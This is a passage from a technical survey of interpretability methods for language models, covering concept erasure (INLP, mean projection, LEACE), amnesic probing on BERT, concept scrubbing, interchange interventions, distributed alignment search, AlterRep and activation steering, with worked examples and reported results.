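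INLP can take many rounds on real activations, which have hundreds of dimensions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, trace this to the type of probe. The usual choice, a support vector machine, finds the widest gap between two classes, so only the activations at the edges of the classes determine its direction. Removing gender from word vectors took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that even after 32 rounds, probes could still detect a correctness signal in five language models, with scores between 0.58 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

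Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a shortcut called mean projection. The researcher subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and deletes the direction of the difference. In the example the averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the edit deletes the first coordinate and leaves $(0, u)$. On word vectors, mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did (34.1% accuracy against 34.9%). INLP also changed other properties of the vectors, and adding random projections after the mean projection reproduced those changes. This suggests that INLP's later rounds damage the vectors in much the same way as random deletions. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few extreme activations can pull a class average away from most of the class.

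LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also uses class averages, but it takes account of how the coordinates vary together. *LEACE* (2023) gives the edit as

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W (x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ its average. $W$ whitens the activation, which means that it rescales the space until every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the activation and the concept, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ keeps only the whitened directions that vary with the concept. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$. For a concept with two values, this simplifies to

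$$r(x) = x - \frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}\sigma}\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activation and $\sigma$ lists each coordinate's covariance with the concept. In the example, $\sigma = (1, 0)$ and the fraction works out to $h_1 - h_2$, which is exactly $z$. LEACE therefore subtracts $z$ from the first coordinate and leaves $(u, u)$, with the unrelated information intact in both places.

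| Edit | What remains of $(z+u,\; u)$ | Average squared size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(u + z/2,\; u + z/2)$ | 0.5, but number is still readable |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\; 0)$ | 3 |
| Mean projection | $(0,\; u)$ | 2 |
| LEACE | $(u,\; u)$ | 1 |

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class average. The usual training losses are convex, so the probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as its loss at the class average. If all classes share one average, no linear probe can therefore have a lower loss than one that gives the same answer every time. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Among all linear edits that make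 the averages equal, with or without a constant shift, LEACE changes the activations least on average. Mean projection also makes the averages equal, but it changes the activations more.

The guarantee concerns the training loss, so accuracy can still be slightly above chance. Suppose singular activations lie at −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and plural ones at 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, yet guessing "plural" whenever the value is positive is right in four cases out of six. The guarantee also covers only the activations used to fit the edit, taken as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that hiding gender across a whole set of biographies can leave it readable within a subset, such as the biographies of nurses.

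### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what a model uses by removing concepts from its representations. They applied INLP to the final layer of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting, so its accuracy was about 94% before the removal.

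The six properties were the word's grammatical relation (such as subject or object), its fine-grained part of speech, its coarse part of speech, its named-entity type (such as person or place), whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. Probes predicted all six with accuracy well above chance.

Two controls accompanied each removal. The random control deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions, to show how much damage any deletion of that size would do. The restoration control gave the model back the true value of the property as a short extra vector and retrained the final prediction step. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the loss. Word-prediction accuracy under each condition was:

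| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | After removal | After random removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

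Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations, part of speech and named-entity type matter for word prediction, while phrase boundaries do not matter at this point in the network. The evidence is strongest for coarse part of speech. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, deleting random directions lowered it by 4, and restoring it brought accuracy back. The evidence is weakest for grammatical relations, because that edit deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much damage. Restoring the grammatical relations left accuracy 20 points below the original, so the edit must have removed other information too. The true gap is wider, because retraining with the extra vector used for restoration raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been deleted.

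The experiment also found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though with only six properties it could have missed a moderate one. The phrase-boundary results show more directly that high probe accuracy does not imply a large effect of removal. Probes identified the boundaries with about 84% accuracy, but removing them did not hurt the model's performance.

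A second version masked the word, so BERT had to infer it from context, and accuracy before the edit was 57%. Removing the coarse part of speech reduced accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. For example, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or a verb for 200 before the edit and 3,982 after it. This is good evidence that the edit removed the intended information, since a model that has lost the distinction between word classes should make this kind of mistake.

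In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues used the same procedure to study subject-verb agreement. Deleting grammatical number with INLP made BERT worse at choosing the verb form, which agrees with Hao and Linzen's finding that reversing number along linear directions reverses the verb's number. Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs in separate subspaces, and that the information moves from noun to verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words. Deleting the noun's number directions at the verb's position could therefore have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number.

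### The same experiment with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated amnesic probing on BERT for the grammatical relation and the two part-of-speech properties. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions. Mean projection and LEACE needed 41, 45 and 12, one for each class. All three methods brought probe accuracy close to the rate for guessing the most common class. BERT's word-prediction accuracy, starting from 94.1%, was:

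| Edit | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than deleting random directions, so on this run INLP provides no evidence that the model uses those two properties. Removing a property with mean projection or LEACE always did more damage than the random control, which barely changed accuracy. In the restoration control, accuracy returned to between 96.6% and 96.8% for every property after either of these smaller edits, compared with 87.1%, 92.2% and 96.6% after INLP.

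The ranking of the properties changed too. Under INLP, the grammatical relation looked the most important, with a loss of 85 points. Under LEACE, the loss was 7 points for the grammatical relation and 23 for the fine part of speech. Elazar and colleagues had declined to rank the properties because the edits removed such different numbers of directions, and the re-run supports that decision.

INLP is also unstable from run to run. For fine-grained part of speech, the original experiment removed 585 directions, and its random control kept 56.5% accuracy, so removing the concept looked much more harmful than removing random directions. In the re-run, INLP needed 765 directions, the random control fell to 4.9%, and that difference disappeared. The masked version of the task showed the same pattern. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the change to random factors such as the probes' starting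 weights. Their results cover one model and come from single runs, though they checked that repeated runs gave similar numbers.

### Removing part of speech from every layer

*LEACE* first repeats amnesic probing, deleting part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The LEACE method has little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP has its largest effect at layer 6. INLP removed 360 dimensions from the activations in 20 rounds and still left part of speech readable, whereas LEACE removed 17. If the LEACE result is right, a researcher using INLP would have located the model's use of part of speech in the wrong half of the network.

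The paper then introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. An edit at one layer changes what all later layers receive, so the procedure works through the layers in order. It fits LEACE to the first layer's activations, applies it, runs the edited activations through the next layer, and repeats this through the last layer. INLP can't do this, since deleting hundreds of directions at every layer reduces a model's output to gibberish.

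The experiment scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, and measured perplexity in bits per byte. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well. The last row gives the score of a baseline that uses only the frequency of each word or word piece. SAL is an older erasure method similar to LEACE, but it ignores correlations between coordinates.

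| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and notes that using SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. Both methods give the same guarantee against linear probes, so the difference in their effects must come from what else they disturb.

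LEACE's figures may also overestimate how much the models rely on part of speech. After scrubbing, the two larger Pythia models predict text worse than the frequency baseline does. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use word frequency and the topic of the text, so at least some of the drop in performance probably happens because the edited activations are unlike those the later layers received in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches only the number of directions deleted. A handful of random directions in a space of thousands carry little of the activation, so deleting them changes it much less than deleting the directions that separate nouns from verbs. A stricter control would also match the size of the edit.

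### What a drop shows and what a null result shows

If removing a concept harms the model more than the matched random control does, and restoring it repairs most of the harm, researchers can conclude that the rest of the network depended on information along the removed directions, at that layer and on those texts. This does not by itself show that the information was the concept, because the removal also erases features that correlate with the concept in the data.

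*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that even in the setting most favourable to the probe, a trained probe gives weight to features other than the concept. Methods based on averages, such as LEACE, have a similar problem. LEACE makes the class averages equal along every direction, so if plural subjects tend to occur in longer sentences, the edit also removes the part of sentence length that differs between singular and plural. Restoring the true label is only a partial check, since the retrained layer can use the label to reconstruct features correlated with it.

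Testing on a task that doesn't need the concept is a more direct way to check whether an edit removed anything else. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntax from transformers trained to translate sentences, then tested whether a simple classifier could still translate individual content words from English into Japanese. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the scrubbing left most of the words' meaning in place. This control measures how selectively an edit removes its target, but not how completely.

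If removing a concept doesn't change the model's behavior, that shows only that the model can do the task without the linearly readable form of the concept at the edited location. The model may have finished using the concept in earlier layers, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain their phrase-boundary result. A redundant copy may survive at another word position. The edit may also have failed, which researchers can detect only by training a new probe on the edited activations. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), new probes could still identify a text's language after the edit had disabled the old ones.

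Even with a perfect edit, a null result has two further explanations. LEACE guarantees only that linear probes cannot detect the concept at the edited layer, so the model may still use it nonlinearly or recompute it in later layers.

### Later layers can rebuild the concept

Elazar and colleagues found signs that BERT rebuilds a deleted concept in later layers. They deleted the coarse part of speech from one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy when the deletion was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was in the second half of the network. These figures come from the version where BERT could see the words, so later layers could have used them to work out the part of speech again.

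*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) provides a sharper case, though not from a language model. It studies AION-1, a transformer trained on galaxy images and brightness measurements, and asks whether the model relies on how spread out a galaxy looks when estimating redshift, which indicates the galaxy's distance. At the output of the first of twelve layers, a linear probe could predict this spatial extent with an $R^2$ of 0.903, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. After LEACE erased spatial extent from that output, a newly trained probe scored 0. One attention step later, a new probe scored 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

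As a control, they fitted the same kind of eraser to randomly shuffled values of spatial extent. It left the probe at 0.902, so the loss at the first layer was specific to the concept. However, the rebuilt version did not fully replace the original. At the end of the network, a probe for redshift fell from 0.918 to 0.865 under the real eraser, but only to 0.908 under the control. The edit did lasting damage, but a researcher who checked only whether the concept was readable downstream would have concluded that the edit had failed.

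Zhang and colleagues fitted their eraser to activations averaged over all positions in the input, so its guarantee applies only to that average. Individual positions may have kept readable information that the next attention step could have collected, in which case the model may not have needed to rebuild the concept. They say the result doesn't establish whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one. Either way, erasing a concept at one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. Scrubbing every layer addresses this, but it no longer shows where in the network the model needs the concept, and the Pythia results suggest that the accumulated edits can do a lot of damage.

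### Nonlinear traces survive

Two classes can have the same average activation and still differ. Suppose that, along some direction, singular activations are either −1 or 1 and plural activations are either −3 or 3, with equal frequency. Both averages are 0, so no linear probe can learn anything and LEACE leaves the direction alone. A probe that squares the value gets 1 for every singular and 9 for every plural. Transformer layers contain nonlinear steps, so the model could in principle make the same distinction.

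Experiments confirm that linear erasure can leave traces of a concept that nonlinear classifiers detect. After INLP, the accuracy of Ravfogel and colleagues' linear classifier in distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. After mean projection, Haghighatkhah and colleagues' nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6%. In vision models, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that LEACE can leave a concept readable by a probe that uses squares and products of the coordinates.

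Nonlinear traces of a concept can remain after linear erasure without the model using them. Whether it uses them matters more when erasure has no effect than when performance drops. If a model gets much worse, the remaining traces were not enough to replace what it lost. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* uses this argument to defend its use of LEACE: removing syntax linearly had a large effect on translation, so most of the syntax the models used must have been linearly encoded. If a model is unaffected, it may still be using a nonlinear trace of the concept.

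Researchers have also tried to remove the nonlinear traces. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations similar across classes, not only the averages. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also deletes much other information, as INLP did. *MANCE* (2026) runs a nonlinear eraser on top of LEACE and tests it on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, measuring how much of the concept can still be recovered and how much of a second, control concept survives.

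Erasers built to defeat one family of nonlinear probes tend to fail against others. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying the activation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form, where no feasible probe could find it and no eraser could identify what to delete.

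## Experiments that swap in another value of the concept

After removing a concept, we can predict only that the model will get worse at tasks that depend on it. Many other kinds of damage also make a model worse, so removal experiments need many controls. With a swap, we can predict the model's new answer. If a model chooses between "is" and "are" by the subject's grammatical number, then replacing the number in its representation of a plural sentence with the value from a singular one should make it produce "is". Random damage rarely produces the predicted word, at least when the model has more than two answers to choose from.

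### Testing a hypothesis with one swap

A swap, or interchange intervention, starts from a hypothesis about a value that the model computes on the way to its answer. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) has an example with numbers:

1. The hypothesis is that the model works out an intermediate number, stores it at a known place and then applies a second operation to it.
2. In the base input, the intermediate number is 2 and the second operation adds 3, so the right answer is 5. In the source input, the intermediate number is 12 and the final answer is 11.
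3. The researcher runs the source, saves the activation at the chosen place and copies it into the base run.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the base run now adds 3 to 12 and answers 15.

An answer of 5 would mean that the swap transferred nothing the model uses, and 11 would mean that it transferred the source's finished answer. Only 15 supports the hypothesis. None of the paper's 384 such swaps on a 9-billion-parameter model that accepts both images and text gave the predicted answer. The edits changed 13 answers and made the original right answer less likely on average. A researcher who recorded only whether the output changed would have counted those 13 cases as evidence for the hypothesis.

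Pairs for subject-verb agreement are simpler. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) pairs phrases such as "The guard near the doctors" with versions that differ only in the subject's number. To check that the result holds outside these templates, it also uses 80 sentences from Wikipedia, each paired with an opposite-number version written by hand. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends making the second prompt by replacing a word because this keeps both inputs ordinary. But these pairs can't show whether a patch transfers the subject's number or the verb the model has already chosen, because both would lead the model to predict the verb that fits the prompt the activation came from.

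### Interchange intervention accuracy

One swap can succeed by luck, so researchers run many and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted output. The score depends on which pairs are tested. If both subjects are singular or both are plural in half the agreement pairs, the hypothesis predicts no change for that half, so a swap that does nothing scores 50%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoided this by counting only pairs for which the intervention changes the output. Even then, an edit that made the model choose between two verbs at random would score about 50%. An IIA of 60% is therefore weak evidence when the model is choosing between "is" and "are", but strong evidence when it could have answered with any word.

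IIA also depends only on which answer scores highest. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that when copying the whole activation already flips the answer, IIA can't show that a learned direction pushes the output further. Some studies report a graded measure instead. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, scores swaps by how much the source's answer gains in probability relative to how much the base's answer loses.

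### Distributed alignment search

To swap part of an activation, a researcher has to know which part. Trying individual neurons can fail even when the network does exactly what the hypothesis says. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* shows this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements, $p$ and $q$, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

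$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

and answers "true" when $O$ is positive. It gets all four combinations right.

Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ stores $p$. In the base, $p$ is false and $q$ is true, and in the source both are true. Swapping $p$ should make the base run answer "true". But the swap combines $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source with $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base, so $O = -0.26$ and the answer stays "false". The swap fails because each neuron holds a mixture of $p$ and $q$. Turning the axes by 20 degrees separates them:

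$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = p, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = q$$

Swapping $y_1$ and turning the axes back gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$, so $O = 0.08$ and the network answers "true".

In this network the right rotation is easy to work out from the weights. In a language model, researchers can learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the same paper introduced:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and start from an arbitrary rotation.
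2. Rotate the base and source activations, copy the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, rotate back and let the model finish its run.
3. Measure how far the output is from the predicted answer, and adjust the rotation to reduce the gap.
4. Repeat over many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that the training did not include.

The researcher chooses the layer, the word position and the number of coordinates $k$. A later version, Boundless DAS (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023), learns $k$ as well.

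INLP and LEACE compute their directions from activations and labels alone, whereas DAS selects directions by how editing them changes the output. DAS can therefore find directions the model relies on even if they aren't the best for reading the concept, but it also favours directions with large effects, whatever the reason for the effect.

The first test of DAS used a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The hypothesis was that the network first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, the best learned rotation had an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for an exhaustive search over groups of neurons. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the first object and does all the comparing at the end,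 scored between 0.49 and 0.55 at every layer, about chance. These figures are the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they are somewhat optimistic, but that can't explain such a large gap between the hypotheses.

The paper also reports running DAS on untrained networks, which can't be computing anything relevant to the task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. DAS can find directions that happen to work if it has enough random structure to search. A high IIA in a very wide layer is therefore more convincing if the same search on an untrained network gives a lower one.

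Training on the output can also select a direction other than the one that carries the concept, which Tanyel and Ayvaz explain with a two-coordinate example. The output is the sum of the two coordinates, and changing the input raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. Copying the whole activation therefore raises the output by 1. A swap along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis raises the first coordinate by 0.85 and the second by 0.35, so the output rises by 1.21. The second coordinate now has a value that neither run produced. Training that rewards larger effects will favor this direction over the first axis, which carries the concept.

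### AlterRep

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep two years before DAS. AlterRep adapts INLP, the removal method used in amnesic probing, to change a concept's value instead of deleting the concept. It was the first close counterpart to amnesic probing.

One experiment tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose a verb. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank lies outside the clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary, then changing the activation at the blank to "inside the clause" should make BERT more likely to write "are", which agrees with "officers". Amnesic probing could predict only that accuracy would fall.

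AlterRep first runs INLP to find eight directions $w_1, \dots, w_8$, each of which separates words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences were all in the past tense, where most verbs don't show number, so that the directions would not pick up number by accident. Let $c_j$ be the activation's coordinate along $w_j$, positive for "inside", and let $h^N$ be everything that lies outside the eight directions. The two edits are then

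$$h^{+} = h^N + \alpha\sum_j |c_j|\,w_j, \qquad h^{-} = h^N - \alpha\sum_j |c_j|\,w_j$$

The "inside" edit puts the word on the "inside" side of all eight probes, and the "outside" edit puts it on the "outside" side. With $\alpha = 1$, a coordinate on the wrong side changes sign and keeps its magnitude. The main experiments used $\alpha = 4$, so a coordinate of −3 becomes 12 under the "inside" edit and −12 under the "outside" edit. The "outside" edit therefore changes the activation even when the word was already on the "outside" side.

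The error was the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". In sentences where the two nouns differ in number, BERT's error was 8% before any edit. The "inside" edit raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but the low starting error left little room for improvement. On the sentences that BERT had got wrong before the edit, the "outside" edit lowered the error by up to 16 points.

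Several controls support the interpretation that BERT uses the clause boundary. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, as the hypothesis predicts. Editing random eight-dimensional subspaces caused small changes that matched none of the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. At every layer above the word embeddings, probes could detect with over 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause, but the edits had the predicted effects only in the middle layers.

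The effect is modest. Even with an edit four times as strong as a mirror image, BERT's error stayed around 22%, so it still preferred the right verb in most cases. The clause boundary, as encoded at the blank in one layer, influences BERT's choice of verb but doesn't determine it. In Hao and Linzen's experiment, reversing grammatical number at the same strength had a much larger effect, but they edited every word position, and they edited the feature that the verb has to match.

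AlterRep's edit always changes the predictions of the eight original probes, but it might not change those of a newly trained probe. A separate test is needed to measure how reliably the edit changes the concept.

### Swapping a task in a larger model

AlterRep and the first DAS experiments used small models. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt had twelve examples of one relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new item to complete.

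They chose the subspace without training on swaps. At layer 30, they measured how activations at the last word position varied together with the output vectors of the correct answers, and kept the directions that accounted for 98% of that shared variation. This left 73 of 4,096 dimensions. They then copied activations from runs with good examples into runs without a consistent relation to follow, and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, at layer 27. Accuracy was:

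| Condition | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Good examples in the prompt | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Whole activation copied | 65.5% | 57.0% |
| Only the subspace copied | 60.5% (73 of 4,096 dimensions) | 53.0% (45 of 3,584) |
| Everything except the subspace copied | 40.0% | 21.0% |

In Llama, copying under 2% of the dimensions recovered 79% of the accuracy that the good examples provide, and copying the other 98% recovered none, so the effect doesn't depend on how many dimensions are copied.

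Tang and colleagues also swapped relations, using items that take part in two of them. Copying the subspace from a run on one relation into a run on the other made the model answer according to the copied relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.5% with no edit, 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace estimated from an unrelated task.

The 40.0% for the rest of the activation depends on the set-up. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the change that examples cause in an activation and added it to a run with no examples. Adding only the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one example but 58% with twelve, so the rest of the activation carries some information about the task. They therefore describe the subspace as the dominant carrier, not the only one.

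The second is that the subspace may carry the answer instead of the relation. Layer 30 is two layers from the end of the model, and the researchers fitted the subspace to the output vectors of the correct answers. The base and source runs also ask about the same item, so a swap that copied the source's finished answer would score as well as one that copied "capital of". There is some evidence that the subspace carries the relation, since the effects of the examples within it cluster by relation (a score of 0.411, where 1 is perfect separation) and hardly at all by prompt format (−0.007). But answers to the same relation are often similar words, such as city names, so the clustering doesn't settle the question.

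### What a successful swap proves

A successful swap shows that the model's output follows the edited part of the activation at that site, for input pairs like those tested. To show that the model uses the copied value in later computation, researchers need pairs for which the predicted output differs from the model's answer to the source input, as in the example where the model should answer 15.

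In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the word that reports this bit, swapping in the bit's opposite value, but left the written word unchanged. The next state depends on both the current state and the next move, so if the model uses the edited value, it should write a particular next bit. It did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% after random edits to the same number of dimensions.

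The researchers then copied the activation from a real run in which the hidden bit had the opposite value but the next move led to a different result. On the first version of the task, the model followed its own next move in 80% of cases and the source run's continuation in 20%. The activation therefore carried a state that the model used in its next step, not just a finished answer.

A swap can also succeed when the subspace holds something other than the hypothesized variable. The paper that introduced DAS reports such a case in BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The hypothesis was that BERT stores whether the first word entails the second, and swapping a 256-dimensional subspace gave an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation, learned inside that subspace, made it possible to swap the identity of one word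 on its own, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT had stored the two words, and the later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check scored about 50% on the network that compares pairs of objects, so that network did store whether the objects matched.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a similar case. A model is given "Anna believes the cup is blue", and swapping the value in a subspace makes it answer "red" when asked what Anna thinks. But a subspace trained on questions about belief also changed the model's answers about reality, so the swap doesn't establish that the subspace represents Anna's belief. The paper also warns that a learned subspace may pass the swap test without being the mechanism the model normally uses.

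A swap changes only what differs between the two runs, so it can't show whether a model relies on a concept that both inputs share. For example, "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" both have third-person subjects. A model needs information about person to avoid writing "am", but swapping number between these sentences doesn't test whether the model uses it. A model could therefore have an IIA of 100% for number and still rely on person. To test for this, a researcher would need to use pairs that differ in person or remove person from the activation.

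Failed swaps are harder to interpret, because the model may encode the concept somewhere other than where the swap was made. Hao and Linzen found that when the subject was the only sign of number in the sentence, reversing number at the subject's position in the early layers made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time. When another verb also agreed with the subject, as in "The author that admires the teachers", the same edit had no effect. In the last layers, edits using directions learned at the subject's position had no effect, but edits using directions learned at the verb's position lowered accuracy to 7.6% in layer 12.

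Swaps can fail even when the subspace is large. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in column-by-column arithmetic. In two versions of a model, the learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swaps on new problems gave the answer that the swapped-in carry should produce in only 1.6% and 12.5% of cases. The model may compute the carry nonlinearly, hold it at several positions or not use it at all, and the failed swaps don't show which.

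### Swapping and steering

Steering also changes a concept's value, but the researcher chooses how far. Barez and colleagues define it as adding a scaled vector to an activation,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ might be a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for two behaviours, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the earlier invented example, a swap changes a plural subject's coordinate from 8 to 2, the value for a singular subject. Steering with a push of −20 gives −12, which no sentence produces. If the model then writes "is", the result shows that a strong enough push along this direction controls the verb, but not that the model uses the difference between 8 and 2.

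Shih and colleagues tested how much this matters for function vectors, a type of steering vector that makes a model perform a task. They worked with one task in each of two models: changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen, and translating English to Spanish in Llama. The prompts contained ten examples, which the researchers either paired correctly or shuffled so that, for instance, "dog" went with "gato". They then tried to restore the task in the shuffled runs. As a reference, they copied the correct run's activation at the last word into one layer and every layer after it, which produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The other edits changed only one layer, and the table gives their effects as a share of the reference:

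| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct run's activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steer, at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steer, at the strength that worked best in calibration | 54.4% | 82.4% |

The effective steering vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Steering worked without recreating the activation the model produces when it performs the task.

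The researchers chose layers 7 and 8 because steering worked well there, but at that depth the last word may not yet have collected much information about the task, so this result doesn't mean that the activation there is irrelevant. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. Patching the whole activation at the last word had almost no effect up to layer 14, and the effect rose steeply only after layer 21. A function vector can thus control a task at a layer where the model has not yet represented the task at the last word.

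The two models also differed in how specific the effect was. In Llama, four other vectors of the same size had effects between −32% and 8% of the reference. In Qwen, a random vector reached 18%, and three vectors built from other tasks or from differences between runs had effects of 61% to 67%, at least as large as that of the task's own vector. Strong steering can damage unrelated behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a comparison in which raising the strength made models worse at following instructions under every steering method tested.

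The boundary between swapping and steering isn't sharp. AlterRep with $\alpha = 4$ starts from the model's own coordinates but multiplies them, and a swap along a DAS direction can produce an activation that occurred in neither run. Researchers can compare the edited coordinates with the range that ordinary sentences produce, but an activation can fall within that range along every direction checked and still be a combination that the model never produces.

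## Tests of whether each edit does what it claims

Interpreting removal and swap experiments requires assuming that the edit changed the concept and nothing else. Several studies test that assumption rather than what the model relies on.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) were the first to directly compare edits that remove a concept with edits that set it to another value. They gave BERT Wikipedia sentences with the verb blanked out, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The aim was to edit the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of any non-subject noun just before the blank ("keys").

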